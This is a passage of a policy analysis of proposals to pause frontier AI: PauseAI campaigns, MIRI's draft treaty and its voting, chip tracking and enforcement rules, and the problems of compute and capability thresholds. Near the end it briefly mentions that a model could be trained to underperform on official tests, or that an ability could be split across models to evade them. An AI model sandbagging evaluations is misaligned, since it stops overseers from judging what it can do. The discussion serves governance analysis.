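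PauseAI's second route to a pause, which would not need a treaty, is to lobby three companies in the AI chip supply chain and the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies paused, the entire AI industry would pause.

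A supply-chain pause would only gradually limit how much larger training runs could get. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, so a pause by Nvidia alone would not stop it, and chips already in data centers would keep working whatever ASML did.

It would also let ASML's management, or the Dutch government, hold back AI development for the whole world. This looks odd from a group that thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control. The best defense is that stopping is easier to reverse than going ahead, which is also the best defense of the 2023 letter's appeal to tech leaders. But PauseAI would need to say who could tell ASML to start again.

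### Whom the campaigns of autumn 2026 addressed

Da Rui and Fournes think politicians already hear good arguments for a pause but lack a reason to act on them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February but asked for more public support. The group therefore uses protests to show politicians how many voters care. It describes the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal". Its leaders would back a better instrument if one appeared, but they believe a movement needs a single clear demand.

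PauseAI's national branches took that demand to different governments. On 15 September 2026, the British branch demonstrated outside Downing Street. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that the branch had spent three years asking the government to bar tech firms from developing the next generation of AI. Britain could do this on its own, without a treaty, at least for companies it can regulate.

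PauseAI's German branch asked its government to start negotiating a treaty with other EU members and partners such as Britain. About 90 people rallied for this at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before a government summit on digital policy, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). The idea is that a small group of countries can begin and the rest can join, but none of the countries named is home to most of the developers that the treaty would have to stop.

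Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. According to *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026), it demanded an international treaty to stop the AI race. The route fits the 2025 version of the proposal, in which no treaty works without the American and Chinese governments.

PauseAI then marched in London on 21 November to demand a formal moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout at around 1,000 and wrote that PauseAI called the rally its largest. Mills does not say who counted, so the number is only a rough guide. It is plausible, since an earlier London protest had drawn 300 people and Foot reported that tens of thousands had signed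 up to the British campaign in September. Two people had attended the branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Like PauseAI's demand, this would require governments to act together. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular online video creators, asks for a milder measure, "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

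Protesters in the "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October wanted AI development to stop so that the American public and Congress could set the rules. The organiser, Irreplaceable, is a non-profit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions launched in August to push for federal legislation. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and campuses, although only about two dozen people came to the one at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that "the people" should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs". The same page quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who called it "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward", which implies that society is already giving permission by not refusing it.

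Irreplaceable takes the nuclear freeze movement as its model, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals together, whereas a law from Congress would bind only one side of the AI race.

It is also unclear what would end the freeze that Irreplaceable demands. Irreplaceable's partners include National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, and its concerns range from human extinction to lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate. Proof that a new model was perfectly controllable would address the concern about extinction, but not a nurse's fear that the model would replace her. Da Rui and Fournes want to keep their movement focused on catastrophic risk, partly because they fear that a broader one would drift into general opposition to AI. A broader coalition can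 put more pressure on Congress, but its members may disagree about when to stop.

On 5 December, hundreds of people marched to Downing Street with Extinction Rebellion and the British group Pull The Plug. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objects to leaving decisions about AI to "governments and tech companies alone". PauseAI's treaty would take the decision away from companies, but governments would still hold the veto. Pull The Plug wants more democratic oversight than this, but does not name a body to provide it. For now, it is asking the British government to listen to the public and regulate.

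## Who would decide under a drafted treaty to halt frontier training?

PauseAI leaves most of the drafting of its treaty to other groups. The most detailed text comes from MIRI, a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a March 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky made the first prominent call for an indefinite worldwide halt.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. Governments would also track every GPU sold, cap training compute, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. Militaries would not be exempt. He did not set an end date, but thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more.

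Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the countries willing to enforce the ban would decide, and they would enforce it on countries that had not joined. He did not propose an agency or a voting rule. If a country outside the alliance built a large GPU cluster, he wrote, the allies should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In a note two days later, he denied that he was proposing a nuclear first strike. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that his alliance would be extraordinary, though he counted Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. But he considered it impossible to carry out a plan that needed every country's signature, as PauseAI's 2024 proposal did.

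In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website has its own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, along with replies to objections. One reply, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, defends making it illegal for anyone to own more than about eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, without monitoring. It argues that setting the limit too low hampers a few people's projects, while setting it too high "means everyone dies". That reasoning would also justify a limit of one chip, or none, so someone has to estimate how dangerous a small cluster is.

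In November 2025, MIRI published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They call their numbers best guesses and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The halt they propose is a prohibition, with a tentative list of conditions for lifting it.

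### Who holds the votes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, check training runs and propose changes to the technical limits. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could act only when all its members agreed, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

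| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Train a model with less than 10²² FLOP | The developer |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
| Exempt a larger run from the ban | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes it |
| Change a limit in an emergency | The Director-General, for thirty days |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The Council, by consensus |
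| Amend the agreement | The Council, by consensus |
| Attack a suspected superintelligence project | Any country in the agreement |

Most countries would join without a seat on the Council. They could recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. They could attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that classifies AI research. The Council could also invite some of them to join its discussions without a vote.

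Deadlock usually keeps the halt in place, because exemptions and amendments need agreement, but it can also end an emergency restriction. Suppose researchers find a method that makes runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous. The Director-General could lower the ceiling that day, but the old ceiling would return after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved the new one. The burden of proof therefore falls on builders who want a large run and on objectors who want a permanent change to the limits.

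### What a developer could still train

Frontier models had already exceeded the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many of their weights are already public, but the agreement would forbid post-training them with more than 10²³ FLOP, which would prevent large improvements. The ceiling is low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because training methods may improve before the agreement takes effect.

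The draft also sets strict rules for training below the ceiling. If a French company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, its government would have to report the run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site at the data center, would then have to approve the run in writing. They must check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft does not limit their reasons for refusing. An inspector could turn the company down because it competes with one back home. France could complain to the Executive Council, but the inspector's own government has a veto there.

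An American company would likewise need a Chinese official's signature, which may be the hardest provision to get Washington to accept. Even after both officials had signed, the technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities until it considered the run safe.

The technical body can exempt some activities from the ceiling, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Nobody needs permission to train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. A hospital could therefore probably train a small model to read scans without asking anyone, whereas under PauseAI's rule it might have to ask an international agency.

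The draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits aims to create superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This presumption is probably false for most developers who would exceed the limits, but it means nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous or what a secret project was for.

### Finding the chips

These limits would have little effect if a country could train models in secret, so enforcement begins with locating chips. Owners would have to report every cluster above a certain size. Governments would check the reports against several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, and look for unexplained heat and power use. They would interview the technicians who build data centers, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors might visit aluminum smelters, which use enough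 electricity to mask the power use of a large data center.

Governments would monitor the biggest clusters first because those are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. In the most detailed schedule, governments begin on the first day with clusters that have the computing speed of more than 10,000 H100 chips. They reach clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters only after two years. But Article V gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters. If it stands as written, an honest government could be in breach for most of the time Scher and colleagues expect the search to take.

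New chips are easier to track. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, argues that monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent secret supply chains. Under the MIRI agreement, monitoring runs from the factory until the chips are installed in a declared facility. Production must stop wherever inspectors cannot track it. Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

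The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and tracking new production would not find them.

Once governments had found a cluster, its owner could keep it but would have to house it in a facility open to monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, while smaller clusters might have to move into them, with the owners using their chips remotely. Inspectors would watch with cameras and power meters, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check the owner's account. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would let a company keep serving its customers but not train a new model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing,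 the owner would have to switch them off.

The treaty would cover military data centers, but foreign inspectors might get less physical access to them and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit that countries may see this difference as unfair. It would also weaken verification, since a military site is an obvious place for a government to put a secret project.

### Why sixteen chips?

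The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, twice the limit suggested on the book's website. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The number comes from how long a small cluster would need to reach the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is half its maximum speed at a low level of numerical precision. For 16 chips:

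- 16 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62,500,000 seconds, or about two years

One chip would need about 32 years to reach the ceiling, but a data center with 100,000 chips could reach it in less than three hours, so finding the large clusters is urgent.

The limit protects the ceiling fairly well, since few people would spend two years on a single illegal run. It protects the approval rule much less, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips could train a model of 4 × 10²² FLOP in a month without seeking the inspectors' required approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models of that size probably pose little risk. That raises the question of why a law-abiding French company should need two foreign signatures to train one.

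Ten people with 16 chips each could also try to train a model together over the internet. Under the draft, chips that work together count as a single cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal but hard to detect. The draft therefore restricts research into training models across scattered machines.

### Permission to do research

The rest of the research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from letting developers build more capable models under the same ceiling. It covers research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including some work on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, is still allowed. The book's earlier text, *Article VIII*, was broader and restricted research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning, whatever its purpose.

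A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. If a doctoral student in Toronto thought of a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual compute, she could ask the division whether she may pursue it. Canada would have a representative there, but the United States or China could veto its answer.

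Each government would punish violations at home. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers from other countries and place auditors in organizations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new idea might come from any of them.

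The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case. A ban on AI research would probably raise the question again and affect many more people, because far more people work on AI than on hydrogen bombs.

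### What happens to a country that cheats

A country that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approves, the suspected country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. It may have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

The Council approves inspections by consensus, which is a major weakness because China could block an inspection if American intelligence found a suspicious building there. The same rule seems to apply when the Council decides whether a country has broken the agreement, since all of its active decisions require consensus. Under that rule, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, while France could not.

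Scher and colleagues seem to expect the two powers to rely on their own intelligence services. Each would run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. This makes sense for two governments that do not trust each other, but it also means that each would keep to the agreement mostly out of fear of what the other would do.

When the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

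Under the draft treaty, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may attack members or non-members without waiting for the Council. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but an attacker that sits on the Council can block an unfavorable finding.

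A country that could not approve a modest training run on its own soil could therefore decide by itself to bomb a data center abroad. The draft allows this because a secret project might succeed while the Council was still debating. But few countries could carry out such a strike, and fewer could do it to a great power, so in practice this provision adds to the influence of the countries that already have the most.

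### Changing the agreement, or leaving it

The Council must circulate a proposed amendment to all parties and explain it. The amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus, without a vote of the other parties. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the treaty text initially requires the support of only two of them.

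The draft does not require national legislatures to ratify amendments. If the president's representative cast the American vote on the Council, the United States could be bound by amendments Congress had not approved. Congress might insist on a say in amendments before ratifying the treaty.

A party can leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, which is the usual wording in arms control treaties. The rest of the exit clause is unusual. The country must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, while the technical body and Council members supervise. After it leaves, other countries are still allowed to attack it if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence.

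These conditions address the real danger that a country might join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraw to race ahead. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. But withdrawal is the main way for a country without a Council seat to object to an amendment, and under these conditions a country that withdrew would lose its AI industry. The United States and China formally face the same conditions, but it is hard to see who would make either of them comply.

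### Two treaties that divide the power differently

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but gives no country a special vote. Each government enforces the ceiling at home and regulates developers who train models above 10²¹ FLOP. The French company would therefore have to show French regulators that it was following appropriate safeguards, and no American or Chinese official would need to agree.

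All the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. They would also promise to negotiate an international agency, which could later adjust the ceiling, or lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti does not give a voting rule for the Geneva meetings, and leaves the agency's membership to the negotiations. The treaty looks more equal than the MIRI agreement partly because it postpones these questions, which are the hardest to settle. Any government that suspected dangerous development would report it to the UN Security Council, where five powers hold vetoes.

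The treaty would enter into force sixty days after a second country ratified it. If Iceland and Fiji ratified it, it would bind them both but stop no frontier training. Miotti's ban also covers possessing and using a model above the ceiling, as well as training one, so countries that joined today would have to shut down the dozens of existing models that the MIRI agreement would leave running.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would begin with audits rather than a halt. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine each developer's models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the public technical agencies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

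Governments would probably find this easier to accept, because they would give up little unless someone found a danger. But it depends heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science, and quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They discuss designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make biological weapons. A clear result might well justify a pause, but by then the dangerous model would exist. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train.

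A network of institutes would also need the right countries as members. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China. A pause that did not reach Chinese developers would have the same problem as the six-month letter.

### Should two governments decide for everyone?

Scher and colleagues limit the Council to two members, the United States and China, mainly because of their leverage. Most frontier development takes place in those two countries. In 2025 they estimated that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Together, the two could bring nearly every other country into the agreement by offering security and access to chips, or by threatening sanctions.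 Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to adapt quickly, which is easier when fewer governments have to approve each change.

Leverage is a good reason to give the United States and China a veto, since neither would join an agreement that let other governments outvote it on its own security. But leverage does not explain why no other country should vote. An amendment could require American and Chinese consent and the support of most other parties. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 member countries.

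A larger Council would be slower, but that matters mainly when the rules need tightening. If a new training method makes small clusters dangerous, a month of debate could be very harmful. Nobody needs to raise the ceiling in a hurry. Yet the draft uses the same two-country consensus for tightening and loosening the rules, so the United States and China could amend the agreement to permit a joint project while the ban continued for everyone else.

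Countries without a seat could answer that they have no vote today either, because a few American and Chinese companies decide what to build. For a country with no AI industry, having the American and Chinese governments decide instead might be an improvement. France and South Korea would give up more, because they could otherwise hope to train frontier models themselves. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would probably not be a party because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with nuclear safeguards.

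The objection is stronger for countries that refuse to join. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of Yudkowsky's TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, defended the threat of airstrikes by arguing that clear treaties with known penalties generally make wars less likely. Another reader replied that bombing a non-member's data center doesn't enforce anything that country agreed to. Yudkowsky argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. But a treaty makes force lawful mainly among the countries that accepted it, so his distinction is least useful in the case that worried his critics.

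His better argument is that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. If that is right, a country's neighbors have a claim to stop it from building one, even if it has signed no treaty. But the same claim would give those neighbors a say in whether the United States and China may resume training, and the MIRI agreement gives them none.

Scher and colleagues leave the Council's membership open to negotiation and expect that countries with particular leverage over AI may get seats. A government that wants a seat would do better to bargain for it before joining, because adding a member later would take an amendment, and each existing member would have to agree to share its veto.

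## How would anyone tell which models a halt covers?

The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so an inspector who knows the plan for a run can apply the rule with a calculator. But nobody has shown that danger starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The number stands in for what the finished model will be able to do, which is what people worry about. The pause proposals contain five kinds of scope test:

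| Scope test | Example | Who could apply it | Before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A named model | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Whoever gets to say what "powerful" means | Only as a guess |
| Parameter count | 10¹² parameters | Anyone who can see the model's design | Yes |
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | An inspector with the training plan and access to the chips | Yes |
| Measured capability | Above 86% on the MMLU exam | A testing body | Only as a forecast |
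| A target | Superintelligence | Nobody yet | No |

### Naming a model or counting its parameters

"More powerful than GPT-4", a natural phrase in March 2023, is hard to turn into a rule. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on the hardware and time OpenAI probably used. PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half that estimate, so a developer that retrained GPT-4 exactly would break a rule meant for more powerful systems.

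A named model also goes out of date as a threshold. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by late 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4, testers could compare new models only with its old scores.

A model's parameters are easy to count, because the designers fix the number before training starts, but the count is a poor guide to capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer model had 30 billion parameters and the older one 72 billion, yet the newer one did better on tests after about a tenth of the training compute. It also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word it produces,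 so a rule would have to specify whether to count all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each word.

### Why most drafts count compute

Scher and colleagues' treaty draft limits training by compute. They would prefer to limit it by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. Compute can be known before training starts, because a developer has to decide how many chips to use and for how long. The Future of Life Institute points out that governments can measure compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that they can also detect it and deny people access to it.

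Even so, outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 public models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that had probably used less but might not have. Its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments have not done better, since existing European, American and British arrangements relied on figures the developers reported themselves. An authority that wants to apply a compute test before training needs the kind of access that the MIRI draft gives its inspectors.

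It also needs a specific number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a ceiling. The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Miotti drafted a treaty with the lowest, 10²⁴, in 2023 and co-wrote a plan with the highest, 10²⁷, in 2025.

The choice affects how easily anyone could catch a cheat. Suppose a secret project wants to reach the ceiling in 100 days, and each H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, as Scher and colleagues assume:

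| Ceiling (FLOP) | Proposed by | H100s needed | What the site would look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | About 116 | Roughly a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 1,160 | A building with cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | About 116,000 | A huge data center, difficult to hide |

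Koopmanschap and Barten, whose work the site descriptions follow, think satellites can reliably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to conceal them. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore fairly easy to enforce, but it would have permitted every model in Epoch AI's list, including xAI's Grok-3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is much more cautious, but a violator could exceed it in a building that looks like any other, which is why the MIRI draft depends so heavily on tracking chips.

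### What algorithmic progress does to a ceiling

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, which let them reach the same capability with less compute. People usually call this algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years:

- 3⁵ = 243
- 243 × 10²⁴ = 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

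A training run at the ceiling would then produce a model as capable as one that took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began. To keep the permitted capability where it started, the authority would have to divide the ceiling by 243, giving about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 could do that much training in 48 days. The new ceiling would also be lower than 10²² FLOP, below which the draft lets anyone train a model without asking.

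This calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate during the halt and is equally fast for every capability and every size of run. It also assumes a rate of three times a year, which now looks doubtful. That estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training. In December 2025, a month after the treaty draft came out, Scher looked at newer models and found rates of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the averaging method. Allowing for the weaknesses of the method, Scher expected about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

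Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly two to six times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times a year from the falling price of running open models.

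Compounding makes these differences enormous:

| Fall in compute needed per year | What a 10²⁴ run matches after five years (FLOP) | Ceiling that would keep capability fixed (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 times | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 20 times | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Ho calls the evidence for all of these estimates shoddy, and the estimates describe progress made while developers were free to train ever larger models, as they would not be under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the biggest improvements help mainly in bigger runs, a ceiling that stops runs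 from growing would also slow measured progress. But the experiments were tiny, and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that much of the recent progress came from better data, which a compute ceiling would not stop.

Another limitation of Scher's figures is that they measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that a larger model has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI points out that this does not give the small model abilities beyond those of the large one. During a halt, models at the ceiling might therefore approach the old frontier quickly and then improve more slowly.

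### When two tests disagree

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026, using current methods. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would ban the run if it exceeded any one of three limits, on parameters, compute or expected capability. The run uses a tenth of the permitted compute, and the developer keeps the model under the parameter limit, so whether the ban applies depends only on whether the model is expected to exceed the capability limit, which is set at GPT-4's level.

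Whether the model would beat GPT-4 depends on how quickly training methods have improved in the roughly 3.7 years since GPT-4's release. If their efficiency tripled each year, they are now about 60 times as efficient, and the run is equivalent to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with GPT-4's methods, nearly three times what GPT-4 used. If their efficiency doubled each year, the run is equivalent to only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would probably fall short.

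The direct evidence suggests that the developer's model would be more capable than GPT-4. Scher found that the compute needed to roughly match GPT-4's score on a set of benchmarks fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. On that trend, about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP was enough by the end of that period. Benchmark scores probably overstate the capability of newer models, since developers train with the benchmarks in mind, but the planned run would use about seven times as much compute as the trend implies is needed.

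So the run is under PauseAI's compute limit but probably fails its capability test, and PauseAI would therefore forbid it unless the developer could guarantee safety. A treaty that only capped compute at 10²⁵ FLOP would allow it. The tests can also disagree the other way, since a less competent developer could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the compute limit, and still produce a model worse than GPT-4.

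PauseAI's capability test depends on how capable someone expects a model to be before it is built. If the developer's forecast counts, the developer can avoid the halt by predicting a weak model. An agency whose forecast counts can forbid nearly any serious training run by predicting a strong one.

### Gains that a training ceiling does not count

OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that the company focused on post-training a smaller model.

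The MIRI draft limits post-training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but that may still allow large gains. For a model the size of Grok-3, 10²³ FLOP is about 0.02% of the original training compute. Yet Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length, gained roughly as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. If a similar method fitted under the limit, a developer could legally make an existing model much more capable.

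Other gains involve no training. A user can have a model attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, let it reason for longer, or connect it to software tools and a memory. The draft's definition of training covers only processes that change a model's parameters, so it excludes these methods.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when it can use more computation on each answer. The user has to pay for that extra computation every time. The expense might protect the public from a poor criminal, but not from a rich company or a government. Even the criminal might be able to afford it. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

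One response is to also count the computation used to run a model, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends for any measure of performance. But an inspector approving a training run cannot know how much computation users will later use to run the model. Someone would have to monitor use, and Ansari found no method that would work against a highly capable state running its own models. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. None of the European, American or British thresholds that Ansari reviewed imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model.

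A simpler response is to lower the training ceiling to allow for extra computation at use. If that computation can improve a model as much as 100 times more training would, the authority could cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. But a single H100 can perform 10²² FLOP in about four months, so the lower ceiling would be nearly impossible to enforce.

### Testing for the danger itself

All these problems come from using a proxy, so Finke finds limits on capability attractive in principle. An agreement could forbid systems that can copy themselves without human help, carry out cyberattacks above a certain level, or do a large fraction of today's intellectual work. Such a rule would not loosen as algorithms improved, because a model that could copy itself would be illegal no matter how little compute it used. Finke thinks the rule might not even need conditions for relaxing it, since it would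 already target the right thing.

Finke does not think governments can write such a rule yet. Nobody has a definition of capability levels that withstands deliberate evasion. A developer could train its model to do badly on the official test, or split a forbidden ability between two models that each pass. Governments would also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to forbid. For example, some countries see an AI that can do most office work as an economic threat, while others pursue it as economic policy.

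Capability tests also come too late to prevent a model from being built, because they need a finished model. Capability limits would work better alongside a compute ceiling, where they could catch models that stayed under the ceiling but turned out to be surprisingly capable.

The timing problem is worst for a ban on superintelligence. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could destroy humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. Until someone builds such an AI, every developer can say that its next model will fall short. The definition explains the purpose of the ban, which the draft enforces through compute limits and restrictions on research.

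### Who moves the line?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to set a compute threshold and keep it current. PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, co-wrote it. The proposed system, called the Compute Pause Button, has two main triggers: the total FLOP in a training run and the speed of a computing cluster in operations per second. The example thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that speed could reach the FLOP threshold in about 28 hours. A smaller cluster could reach it in a month without setting off the speed trigger, so the two triggers have to work together.

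Memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use these for secondary checks, because they are too complicated and variable to be a clear trigger. They also reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

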